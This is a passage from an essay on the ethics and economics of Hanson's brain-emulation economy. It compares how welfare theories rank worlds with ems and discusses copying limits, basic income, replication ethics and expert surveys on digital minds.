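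This example doesn't require anyone to want offspring. Bostrom's argument about common pools leads to the same result through selection, because the lineages that copy themselves most receive most of the money. Human welfare states have the same weakness in principle, but people have few children and take years to raise them. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) estimates that the number of uploads, his word for ems, could double in days or less. He concludes that a guaranteed minimum income with unlimited copying would quickly go bankrupt, however fast the economy grew. If the number of ems doubled every week and tax revenue doubled every month, a stipend of $1 an hour would fall to about 12 cents after four weeks.

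Expanding into space would only postpone the problem. Bostrom points out that even if settlers moved outwards at the speed of light, their resources would grow only polynomially, while an unrestrained population grows exponentially.

The remedy that *Superintelligence 17* reports is to make parents provide for their own offspring. An em that wanted a copy would then have to split its savings or stipend with the copy, and other lineages would lose nothing. This would stop transfers from turning M into D, but it wouldn't be enough to produce E. Employers could still finance copies out of expected profit, as they did for most of the ems in M, without drawing on the pool. If ems with a stipend used it to work shorter hours, employers could replace the lost labor with new copies that have no stipend. E therefore also needs a limit on profitable copying.

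One commenter in the reading group observed that many people want to give capital to those who have none and also think the repugnant conclusion is bad. But a society that keeps redistributing away from groups that restrict their fertility brings about the outcome they think is bad. This seems right when copying is free, and D is an example.

A cap would also raise em wages without any tax. The earlier production formula has exponents of 0.6 for labour and 0.4 for capital. Under that formula, if capital grows tenfold while the number of ems stays fixed, wages rise to two and a half times their original level and the return on each unit of capital falls by three quarters. So the cap moves income from owners to workers, perhaps more than the tax does. But it would also slow the growth that makes humans rich, because that growth depends on free copying.

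### An equal income for humans and ems

Many people propose a universal basic income for humans who lose their jobs to AI. Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if digital minds had an equally good claim to it and could multiply freely. An equal payment would have to fall below a human's living costs, towards the cost of running a digital mind. On the earlier figures, an em costs about $17,500 a year to run around the clock, and a human's living costs are $40,000. A payment at the em's level would cover less than half of the human's costs, and even less if hardware got cheaper.

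Humans might do even worse if the government rationed payments by how much good each payment did. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that sustains a human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. A government trying to sustain as much life as possible would fund the digital minds, because the same energy would give them 120 months of life in total instead of giving a human one.

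They conclude that avoiding this outcome requires unequal treatment, limits on reproduction, or some of both. Unequal treatment favours humans over minds with at least equal moral status and greater need. Limits on reproduction would violate reproductive liberty if a government imposed them on people.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that unequal payments need not be discriminatory. Many countries pay disability benefits to people who need more to live on, and few other citizens feel wronged. By the same reasoning, a human could receive $40,000 and an em $17,500. This is a good answer to the charge of discrimination, but it doesn't protect the budget, because each new em would still have a claim to $17,500. If the money ran out, officials would again have to choose between keeping one human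 alive and keeping two ems running.

Limits on copying seem easier to defend. Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing a rule by asking whether we would accept it for humans with the same abilities. They think that if people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes in a reactor, societies would soon require parents to post a bond for each child's needs, or would issue permits. Few people would call such rules oppressive. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) add that equal moral status is compatible with different rules about reproduction, and that a universal safety net would need such rules in the short run if digital minds could use it.

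Most copying in Hanson's economy also has little to do with parenthood. An employer who orders ten thousand more copies of a contract lawyer is hiring staff, so limiting such orders is more like a labour law than a one-child policy. The objection from reproductive liberty is stronger when an em wants a copy of itself for company and can afford to support it.

### A ten-thousandth for humans

Shulman and Bostrom also look for a division of resources that people with opposed values could accept. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to digital "super-beneficiaries" (beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being), and giving 99.99% to the super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. They say the third division is about 99.99% as good as the second for a totalist, and may be at least 90% as good as the first for an ordinary human.

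The totalist half of this claim follows by simple arithmetic if welfare rises in proportion to resources. The human half depends on the economy becoming so large that a ten-thousandth of it is a fortune. The forum post criticises Shulman and Bostrom for never explaining the 90%, and suggests that they may be assuming money matters less the more of it someone has. It adds that Bostrom had earlier expressed doubts about this, because a very rich civilisation might invent expensive new ways for humans to live well.

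To test the figure on the running example, suppose each doubling of a human's wealth adds 5 points of welfare, so the 64-fold gain described earlier raises someone from 50 to 80. Suppose also that the economy doubles every month and that humans start out owning all of it.

| Humans' share of wealth | Human welfare after one year | Human welfare after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 110 | 170 |
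| 10% | 93 | 153 |
| 0.01% | 44 | 104 |

After one year of monthly doubling, humans with a 0.01% share are poorer than before the ems arrived, and worse off than in H. After two years, the share is 61% as good for them as owning everything, and it would take about ten years to reach 90%. So it matters a great deal when the division takes effect. The 90% claim would hold much sooner if human welfare levelled off at some comfortable maximum, which may be what Shulman and Bostrom have in mind.

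Even so, 104 after two years is more than humans have in M. They could give up nearly everything and still live splendidly, provided that they waited for the growth and then divided the remainder widely. (An average of 104 is no comfort to a human whose neighbours own the whole 0.01%.)

In the later paper, Bostrom and Shulman list several possible minimums for humanity. The most generous, which they consider the hardest to justify, is control of a significant fraction of all natural resources and wealth, for example 10%, broadly distributed. In the table, after two years, that share is 90% as good for humans as owning everything. A totalist would lose about a tenth of the achievable welfare instead of a ten-thousandth. On these assumptions, 10% comes closer to satisfying both sides during Hanson's em era.

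### Are subsistence ems super-beneficiaries?

Shulman and Bostrom's totalist wants the 99.99% to go to minds that benefit unusually much from a given amount of resources. Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways a mind might do so, several of which require designing the mind from scratch. Ems get bored and have desires as humans do, whereas an engineered mind might never tire of its pleasures, or might want only that at least fourteen stars exist.

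Three of the nine items on the list clearly apply to ems, which are easy to copy, cheap to run and able to think fast. According to the forum post, ease of copying doesn't belong on the list, because having more digital minds raises their total welfare without making any of them better at converting resources into welfare.

Subsistence ems are also an inefficient way to produce welfare, despite their low running costs. In the earlier comparison of costs, a human at 80 who lives on $40,000 a year produces far more welfare per dollar than ems at 2, so a totalist would be foolish to spend 99.99% of the world's resources on more such ems. The argument starts to work only if ems live much better, for instance at 50.

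Speed gives ems a different advantage. A human who already has a good home, good health care and a few million dollars gains little from another million, but an em can spend it on faster hardware and fit more experience into each year. Shulman and Bostrom cite Hanson's estimate that running an em twice as fast costs close to twice as much, up to speeds well beyond a human's, so ems can keep buying more experience long after extra money has stopped being much use to a human. This is a reason to give ems the money humans would spend on luxuries, but not the money that keeps humans comfortable.

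### The case for leaving human property alone

A tax that produced E would leave the humans at 3, far below the 50 they have in H. Many would say that imposing such a tax is wrong. As Shulman and Bostrom note, deontological theories often regard giving away one's own wealth as admirable but optional, and taking other people's wealth as wrong.

Some of the humans will also have prepared. In 1994, Hanson advised that people who expected ems should diversify into mutual funds and real estate, look for ways to sell fractions of their future wages, and otherwise save more. Someone who followed this advice for thirty years gave up holidays and a larger house to be safe when wages collapsed. In E, they would have the same welfare as a neighbour who had spent everything.

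The speed of em history also gives a practical reason not to take human wealth, as Caplan argued too. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars, revolutions and expropriations kept happening as often as in the past, but on digital timescales, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them. A rule against ever taking human wealth is easier to maintain than one that allows it for a good cause, because every later generation of ems could find its own good cause.

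Shulman and Bostrom defend human property on roughly these grounds, as a sensible compromise while people are unsure which moral theory is right. They compare humans to other minorities that are expensive to support: the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. The Royal Family is the closest match to the humans in M, but most of the comparisons don't fit very well. People support the elderly and the disabled because of their needs, whereas the humans in M are at 80 and the ems who would let them keep their wealth are at 2.

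### The case for taxing it

The strongest reasons for sharing are that ems are people of equal standing and that they need the money more. Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, regardless of what they are made of or how they came to exist. They accept that very alien minds might deserve different treatment, but say this doesn't apply to whole brain emulations. Humans also couldn't easily claim that they are only looking after their own community, since ems would be their advisers, administrators and factory workers.

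Many ems would also have short lives because nobody would pay to keep them running. Shulman and Bostrom think that a mature mind may have an especially strong claim to help if it could live for centuries but dies young for lack of a subsidy.

The source of the money also weakens the argument from entitlement. Savings may explain why the humans have 50 in H, but the humans rise to 80 in M because ems work on their machines and pay them rent, so it is much harder for them to claim they earned the extra 30 points.

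A tax could take only those 30 points. If each unit the humans gave up did as much good for the ems as in the move from M to E, the ems would rise from 2 to about 2.4. They would probably do somewhat better, because the humans would lose their least valuable luxuries first. The result would have the same population as M, higher total and average welfare, and more equality, so Parfit's premise ranks it above M. In terms of welfare, it would be a mere addition to H, because no human would be worse off than in H and the ems would still have lives worth living.

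This smaller tax is much easier to defend than E, though an egalitarian will ask why humans should keep 50 when the ems have 2.4. It also doesn't give humans a reason to prevent ems from existing. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, whom Shulman and Bostrom discuss, argues that people have reason not to create beings whose claims would override their own, and humans who expected to end up at 3 would find that argument very persuasive.

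In 1994 Hanson suggested a tax that would instead move money from ems to humans. If voters demanded action against ems, he thought politicians should tax uploads and their copies rather than ban them, and pay the proceeds to those who would otherwise lose. He conceded in a footnote that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich. Taxing the human owners would be fairer, because in the variant of M where some humans have no assets, Hanson's tax could take from ems at 2 to help humans at 8 while leaving the owners at 88.

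### Ways to limit copying

All this sharing requires some way to stop the ems' numbers from growing with their income. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a LessWrong post that responds to Hanson, lists six ways the future might avoid near-subsistence living standards. The post discusses populations in general, and some of the six look weaker when applied to ems.

Two of them wouldn't limit copying. Economic growth might continue without limit, but it would also have to outpace a population that can double in days. Wars, diseases or other disasters might keep numbers down, but the survivors would be better off only because the others had died.

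Countries might also limit their populations to stay powerful, since a country that spends too much on people and too little on machines falls behind. With ems, the most productive mix of ems and machines is reached when an extra em adds only as much output as it costs, and competition already leads to that mix. In the comments, the post's author suggests that a country with many machines per person could still produce plenty of consumer goods in peacetime, but that would help ems only if they owned some of the machines.

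Ideas might also persuade people to spend their resources on spreading ideas instead of having children. Hanson asked why having children couldn't be a good way to spread an idea. For ems it would be an excellent way, because a copy starts with all of the original's beliefs. Commenters proposed gentler measures, such as tax incentives or default birth control that people can switch off. The reply was that those who ignore the incentives or switch off the birth control will have most of the descendants. This objection is stronger for ems than for humans, whose children often reject their parents' way of life. If one em in a thousand copied itself without restraint, and its descendants doubled every week, they would outnumber all the others in ten weeks.

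In one version of enforcement, countries limit their own populations and have defences strong enough to keep out invaders and immigrants. Hanson replied that this could keep incomes high in those countries without raising the global median. Ems might also make such defences harder to maintain. Bostrom and Shulman point out that killing a country's people destroys its production, whereas an attacker who hacks and replaces a digital population can take over working hardware.

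In the other version, a single authority sets the limit for the whole world. Bostrom calls this authority a singleton. It could be a world government, a stable alliance or even a self-enforcing moral code. He thinks only a singleton could control evolution in the long run. A country that limited itself would fall behind countries that didn't, and with ems this could happen very soon. He admits that a singleton would increase the risk of a permanent global tyranny.

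Any authority would also have to search private computers for hidden copies. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital inspector could examine a machine, report any crimes and then discard its other memories of the visit. If its code were public, owners could check that it would keep their secrets. Still, encryption might make some things easier to hide.

Once the authority could enforce a limit, it would have to choose a method. Permits fix the number of ems directly, as in E, but someone has to decide who gets the permits. Requiring employers to post a bond for each copy's future needs makes them pay in advance for the copy's decent standard of living, and lets the number of ems adjust.

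Hanson's tax could work too, if it applied only to new copies. Suppose the tax were $1 for each hour a copy would run. Replacing an em would then cost an employer $3 an hour instead of $2, so existing ems could ask for almost $3. Much of the cost would fall on employers and their customers, and the revenue could support humans without assets. But if the government paid the revenue to every em equally, including new copies, it would recreate the stipend that pays for more copying.

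## How many emulations to count, and how well they live

Lawmakers who want to limit copying must decide what counts as one em. If every copy needs a permit, a copy that answers one customer's question and then ends uses up as much of the quota as one that works for a century. The same problem affects every ranking of the mixed world M, since its trillion ems could each last for a whole career or a single errand.

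On Hanson's account, most emulations (ems) would be short-lived copies made for a particular task. These copies, which he calls spurs, do most em work. They begin at the start of a working day and end or retire by its close. Many of their tasks take an hour as the em experiences it. For an em that runs a thousand times faster than a human, that hour takes 3.6 seconds of clock time, so one machine could host 24,000 such lives in a day.

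### One em and its 300 copies

Suppose one em runs for a subjective year. During that year it makes 300 copies, each of which works for an hour and then ends.

| What we count | Result |
|---|---|
| Lives | 301 |
| Subjective time | 9,060 hours, or about 1.03 years |
| Distinct originals | 1 |

The copies make up 99.7% of the lives but have only 3.3% of the experience.

Now suppose that every subjective hour contains one unit of welfare. The original could have done the same work itself by running 300 hours longer. The number of hours lived would be the same, and each would be just as good.

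| Score | One em and 300 copies | One em that runs 300 hours longer |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 9,060 | 9,060 |
| Average per life | 30.1 | 9,060 |
| Total, with a critical level of 10 per life | 6,050 | 9,050 |
| Sum of square roots, one per life | 394 | 95 |

The total is the same however we divide the hours into lives, so a totalist doesn't need to decide what counts as one em. The other scores change enormously. An averagist who counts lives must think the copies are a disaster, while a prioritarian who adds up square roots must think they are a great improvement. Both conclusions are hard to believe, since no hour is better or worse in one case than in the other.

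Averaging over hours instead of lives would bring back the averagist's reason to switch ems off. We could instead credit each copy with the welfare in the past it remembers. If the em makes its copies at even intervals, they remember about half a year on average, and the 301 lives appear to contain 1.3 million units of welfare. That is 146 times the total actually experienced, because the same hours are counted many times.

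A better rule might treat the copies as episodes in a single life. Hanson expects ems to see it that way, and to think of a copy's end as something they choose not to remember. This seems reasonable for a copy that lasts an hour, but not for one that has its own career and marriage, and there is no obvious point where one case turns into the other. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed experts about conscious computer systems. They considered giving the experts a rule for telling one mind from another but left it out, partly because they struggled to find a suitable one.

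A low lifetime score may only reflect how short these lives are. A human who accumulates 80 units of welfare over 80 years averages one unit a year. An hour at that rate is worth about 0.0001 units, so M's 2,000 billion units of em welfare could come from 17,500 trillion pleasant one-hour lives.

### Fast minds

The count also depends on how fast the ems run. An em's running cost rises roughly in proportion to its speed, so hardware that runs a trillion ems at human speed could instead run a billion ems a thousand times faster. Humans would then outnumber ems by ten to one, but the ems would still experience a hundred times as much subjective time.

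Totalists usually treat the two populations as equally valuable if their subjective hours are equally good. This assumes that a pain or pleasure matters more because it *feels* longer, which the philosopher Mogensen disputes in *Welfare and Felt Duration*. He considers two accounts of why time can seem slow. On the first, time seems slow when our thoughts race ahead of the events around us. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour felt that the car took five minutes to stop, when it took a few seconds. Mogensen replies that a pain is no worse merely because the sufferer's other thoughts are moving quickly. The second account concerns how the brain processes perceptions, and he thinks felt duration doesn't matter on that account either.

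If welfare is measured by clock time instead of subjective time, a billion fast ems have a thousandth as much of it. Their total in M would fall from 2,000 billion units to 2 billion. M would then total 802 billion, barely more than the 800 billion in R, the world with unfeeling machines.

Mogensen admits that he can't rule out a better account of felt duration. A simpler reason to count subjective time is that a fast em has more experiences. In one clock hour it can live through nearly six weeks of work, conversation and sleep, even if time doesn't seem slow to it. Mogensen rejects a related argument based on digital reproductions of experiences. But if a thief tortured a fast em for one clock hour, most people would probably think it had suffered for six weeks.

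### Do near-identical lives add less?

If a trillion ems descend from about 1,000 humans, the average clan has a billion members. In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Kent (2019) asks whether so many similar lives are worth as much as the same number of different ones.

He imagines that Alice, Bob and others, all aged 21, are dying of a disease that has spared their brains. Programmers have just enough time to scan them, and can then run Alice's life N times or run N different people once each. Every life would be equally good, and none would affect the outside world. The programs are deterministic, so Alice would live exactly the same life each time without knowing about the repeats. If each life has value V, both options are worth N × V, and repeating Alice is probably cheaper because it needs only one scan.

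Kent describes two intuitions that conflict with this sum. "Replication inferiority" is the view that repeating Alice is worth less than running different people, and "replication futility" is the view that the repeats are worth nothing. Two reasons for futility are that a second run seems to give Alice nothing new, and that the runs may not be separate experiences. If consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, it may not matter how many times the process happens. Even one computer could be counted as several running side by side, if we imagine dividing each of its wires lengthwise.

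Kent finds it hard to escape the intuition that creating a billion identical Alices would be less good than creating a billion different people. He adds that tiny differences can't restore the missing value. If two runs differ only in the shade of a spot that appears briefly in Alice's vision, and only slightly, he thinks the second is worth hardly more than an exact repeat.

Few of Hanson's ems would be exact repeats, since copies have different experiences from the moment they separate. Two lawyers from the same clan who spend fifty years with different clients may lead quite different lives. But a thousand one-hour copies that check nearly identical contracts come close to Kent's case, so any discount would apply mostly to the short lives.

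Even a partial discount can change the rankings. Suppose a clan's value grows only with the square root of its size. M's ems then contribute 63 million units instead of 2,000 billion, and M's total is 800.06 billion. A totalist still prefers M to the human-only world H, because the humans are richer, but is nearly indifferent between M and R. Replacing the humans also becomes much harder to justify, because the number of ems at 2 needed to make up for the loss of all the humans rises from 400 billion to about 160 million trillion. Kent notes that the repugnant conclusion might fail for the same reason, if lives barely worth living are alike in being drab.

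Averagists could prefer M to H. If each clan counts as one life, M has 10 billion humans and only 1,000 ems, so its average is almost exactly 80, compared with 50 in H.

The discount is much less attractive for bad lives. On the futility view, a thief who ran a million identical copies of a stolen mind in agony would do no more harm than one who ran a single copy. Kent's experiment involves only good lives, and someone could apply the discount to those alone, arguing that variety makes happiness more valuable but suffering doesn't need variety to be bad. Someone who thinks the identical runs are a single experience can't make that exception.

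Kent doesn't claim to have a satisfactory rule. He warns against applying one to people alive now, because a measure of how similar lives are could easily become an excuse to dehumanise a disfavoured group. He suggests that any sensible measure would put every pair of existing humans infinitely far apart.

### Would ems enjoy their lives?

Hanson expects ems to work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day. In a passage Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson argues that this need not make them miserable. Automation would leave most ems with at least modestly challenging jobs. Since nearly all ems would be poor, poverty would not carry the low status it has in a rich society. They could also look forward to a comfortable retirement of indefinite length.

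In the discussion of *Superintelligence 18*, a commenter objected that comfort can improve a life only so much, and that ems who enjoy their surroundings would lose their jobs to ems who ignore theirs. Hanson answered that surroundings can be luxurious without being distracting.

Caplan disagrees with Hanson about which workers employers would copy. He asks why employers who could copy anyone wouldn't choose the most robot-like humans, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". Such people might well be happier as ems than most of us would be, so choosing them doesn't by itself imply low welfare. The greater danger is that docile workers would put up with bad treatment. Caplan also asks why employers wouldn't threaten ems with pain, since such threats work badly on free workers only because they can quit. In a later post on Econlib (2016), he suggests that employers could give a few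 dozen copies life-or-death incentives, see how much they accomplish, and then threaten the remaining copies with pain unless they do as well.

Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine and physical labour. He wrote that the best comparison for ems is the few hundred most productive people alive today, who aren't motivated by pain. After reading up on the economics of slavery, he reported in a later Overcoming Bias post, *Caplan Debate Status*, that he still couldn't find a rationale for the claim that all ems would be slaves, let alone for the claim that they would lack human-like personalities.

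Hanson's reply is convincing for jobs that require initiative. It is weaker for a one-hour task that thousands of earlier copies have done, because the employer knows what to expect and the copy has no future career to protect.

Copying can also make it hard to tell how well ems live, even from their own reports. Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, describes an employer who lets one em take a holiday every day. Each morning the employer makes a thousand copies of it, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays and starts work cheerfully. Asked about their lives, the copies would truthfully describe the holidays, but 99.9% of the hours that the em and its copies live through are work.

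Alexander worries more about direct control of ems' minds. Employers could keep their workers permanently on the equivalent of a strong stimulant, so that their thoughts never wandered, and could control the reward centres of their brains. He considers this more abject than slavery. Someone who thinks welfare consists only of pleasure might have to give such an em a very high score, while someone who thinks a good life also needs freedom, friendship or knowledge could put it near zero. So we might know everything about what an em feels and still disagree about whether its welfare is 2 or 60.

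Bostrom (2017), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, argues that if an em's mood is easy to adjust, we can't infer it from the em's surroundings. The owners of capital would choose whatever mood made their workers most productive. People today rate their happiness at about 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, but that is weak evidence about ems. Cheerfulness may have evolved to show others that someone was healthy and well regarded, and employers might have no use for it.

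Bostrom says that if joyful eagerness is the most productive state for most jobs, the em economy could be "quite paradisiacal", but if anxious concentration works best, it could be dreadful. A small difference in output might decide which happens. Suppose anxious ems produce 5% more on the same hardware, and employers have a profit margin of 2%. Competition would then lower prices until employers with contented ems lost money. Because so much is uncertain, Bostrom wants someone to be able to intervene if things go wrong, and wants ems to have a way out if their lives become worse than nothing. Hanson expects that ems will usually have a right to suicide, though docile, workaholic ems might not use it.

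### Would competition preserve consciousness?

Bostrom also asks whether these workers would remain conscious. Ems might begin as faithful copies of conscious brains, but competition would reward every change that saved money. After enough changes, they might no longer resemble brains or feel anything. M would then have become R, perhaps without anyone noticing.

When an Econlib reader suggested removing self-awareness from ems, Hanson answered that nobody knows of a part of the brain that one could cut out to do this while leaving the rest working. This is a good answer to a proposal to remove self-awareness in a single operation, but it doesn't rule out ems losing it gradually over thousands of small modifications.

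Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that even if a mind's material doesn't affect its moral status, it doesn't follow that a computer could be conscious. So we would still need to know whether an em has any feelings to count.

### What experts expect

The best available evidence about expert opinion is Caviola and Saad's survey of 67 people in February and March 2025. Participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. For most questions, a "digital mind" meant a computer system that has subjective experience and can be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human.

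| Claim | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Digital minds are possible in principle | 90% |
| Some brain simulations could in principle have subjective experience | 88% |
| Some machine-learning systems could in principle have it | 70% |
| Someone will create a digital mind by 2040 | 40% |
| Someone will create one by 2100 | 65% |
| The first digital mind will be a brain simulation | 15% |
| The first will be a machine-learning system | 50% |

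The participants therefore thought ems were good candidates for consciousness but didn't expect them to come first. Some cited the poor record of large brain-simulation projects.

Caviola and Saad then asked participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median forecast was that digital minds would together have the welfare capacity of a billion humans within 5 years and of a trillion humans within 10. Forecasts varied widely, and a few participants expected such slow growth that the mean time to reach a trillion was almost 500 years, even excluding those who answered "never". Welfare capacity measures how much digital minds could gain or suffer, so a trillion humans' worth of it could contain great happiness or misery.

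On the same assumption, 52 participants judged whether the overall welfare of digital minds would be positive or negative ten years after the first one. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), the median was 5 and the mean 4.4. About a fifth of the participants expected overall welfare to be negative. Optimists thought designers might deliberately make digital minds happy, or happy ones might be more productive. Pessimists expected mistreatment, neglect or suffering during training.

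Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably has too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. They point to a larger and more representative survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, in which AI researchers and the American public both gave 2050 as the year by which there is a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience.

For M, the answer about brain simulations matters most. If we treat 88% as the chance that ems are conscious, their expected welfare in M is 1,760 billion units instead of 2,000 billion, and a totalist still clearly prefers M to R. But this use of the figure goes beyond what participants were judging, which was what is possible in principle. The welfare forecasts are less relevant to ems because they concern machine-learning systems, which would not be copies of a person who loved the job.

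### The rankings at three levels of em welfare

This evidence doesn't justify confidence that ems would be at 2. A score of −1 would fit frightened workers whose lives are slightly worse than nothing, and 60 would fit Hanson's more cheerful descriptions. The table compares M with H and R at all three levels, assuming that every em has the same welfare and counts as one life. The humans are at 80 in M and R, and at 50 in H.

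The number of lives counted matters most for the averagist's approval of M when ems are at 60. M's average is then 60.2. If each em's 60 units were divided among a hundred short-lived copies, the average would be 0.6, and M would again rank below H.

The view that puts excellent lives first counts less than excellent lives only to break ties. It therefore ranks M above H even when ems are at −1, and would do so however much they suffered. This result is strange, and anyone who holds the view needs a separate rule for lives below zero.

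| View | Ems at −1 | Ems at 2 | Ems at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | Worse than both | Better than both | Better than both |
| Averagism | Worse than both | Worse than both | Better than H, worse than R |
| Egalitarianism, with total welfare | Worse than both | Better than both | Better than both |
| Egalitarianism, with average welfare | Worse than both | Worse than both | Better than H, worse than R |
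| Prioritarianism, added up | Worse than both | Better than both | Better than both |
| Critical level of 5 | Worse than both | Worse than both | Better than both |
| Critical range from 0 to 5 | Worse than both | On a par with both | Better than both |
| Excellent lives first | Better than H, worse than R | Better than both | Better than both |
| Only people who exist in both worlds count | Better than H, equal to R | Better than H, equal to R | Better than H, equal to R |
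| The same, but bad new lives also count (the Asymmetry) | Worse than both | Better than H, equal to R | Better than H, equal to R |
| Totalism, with human welfare counted ten times | Better than H, worse than R | Better than both | Better than both |
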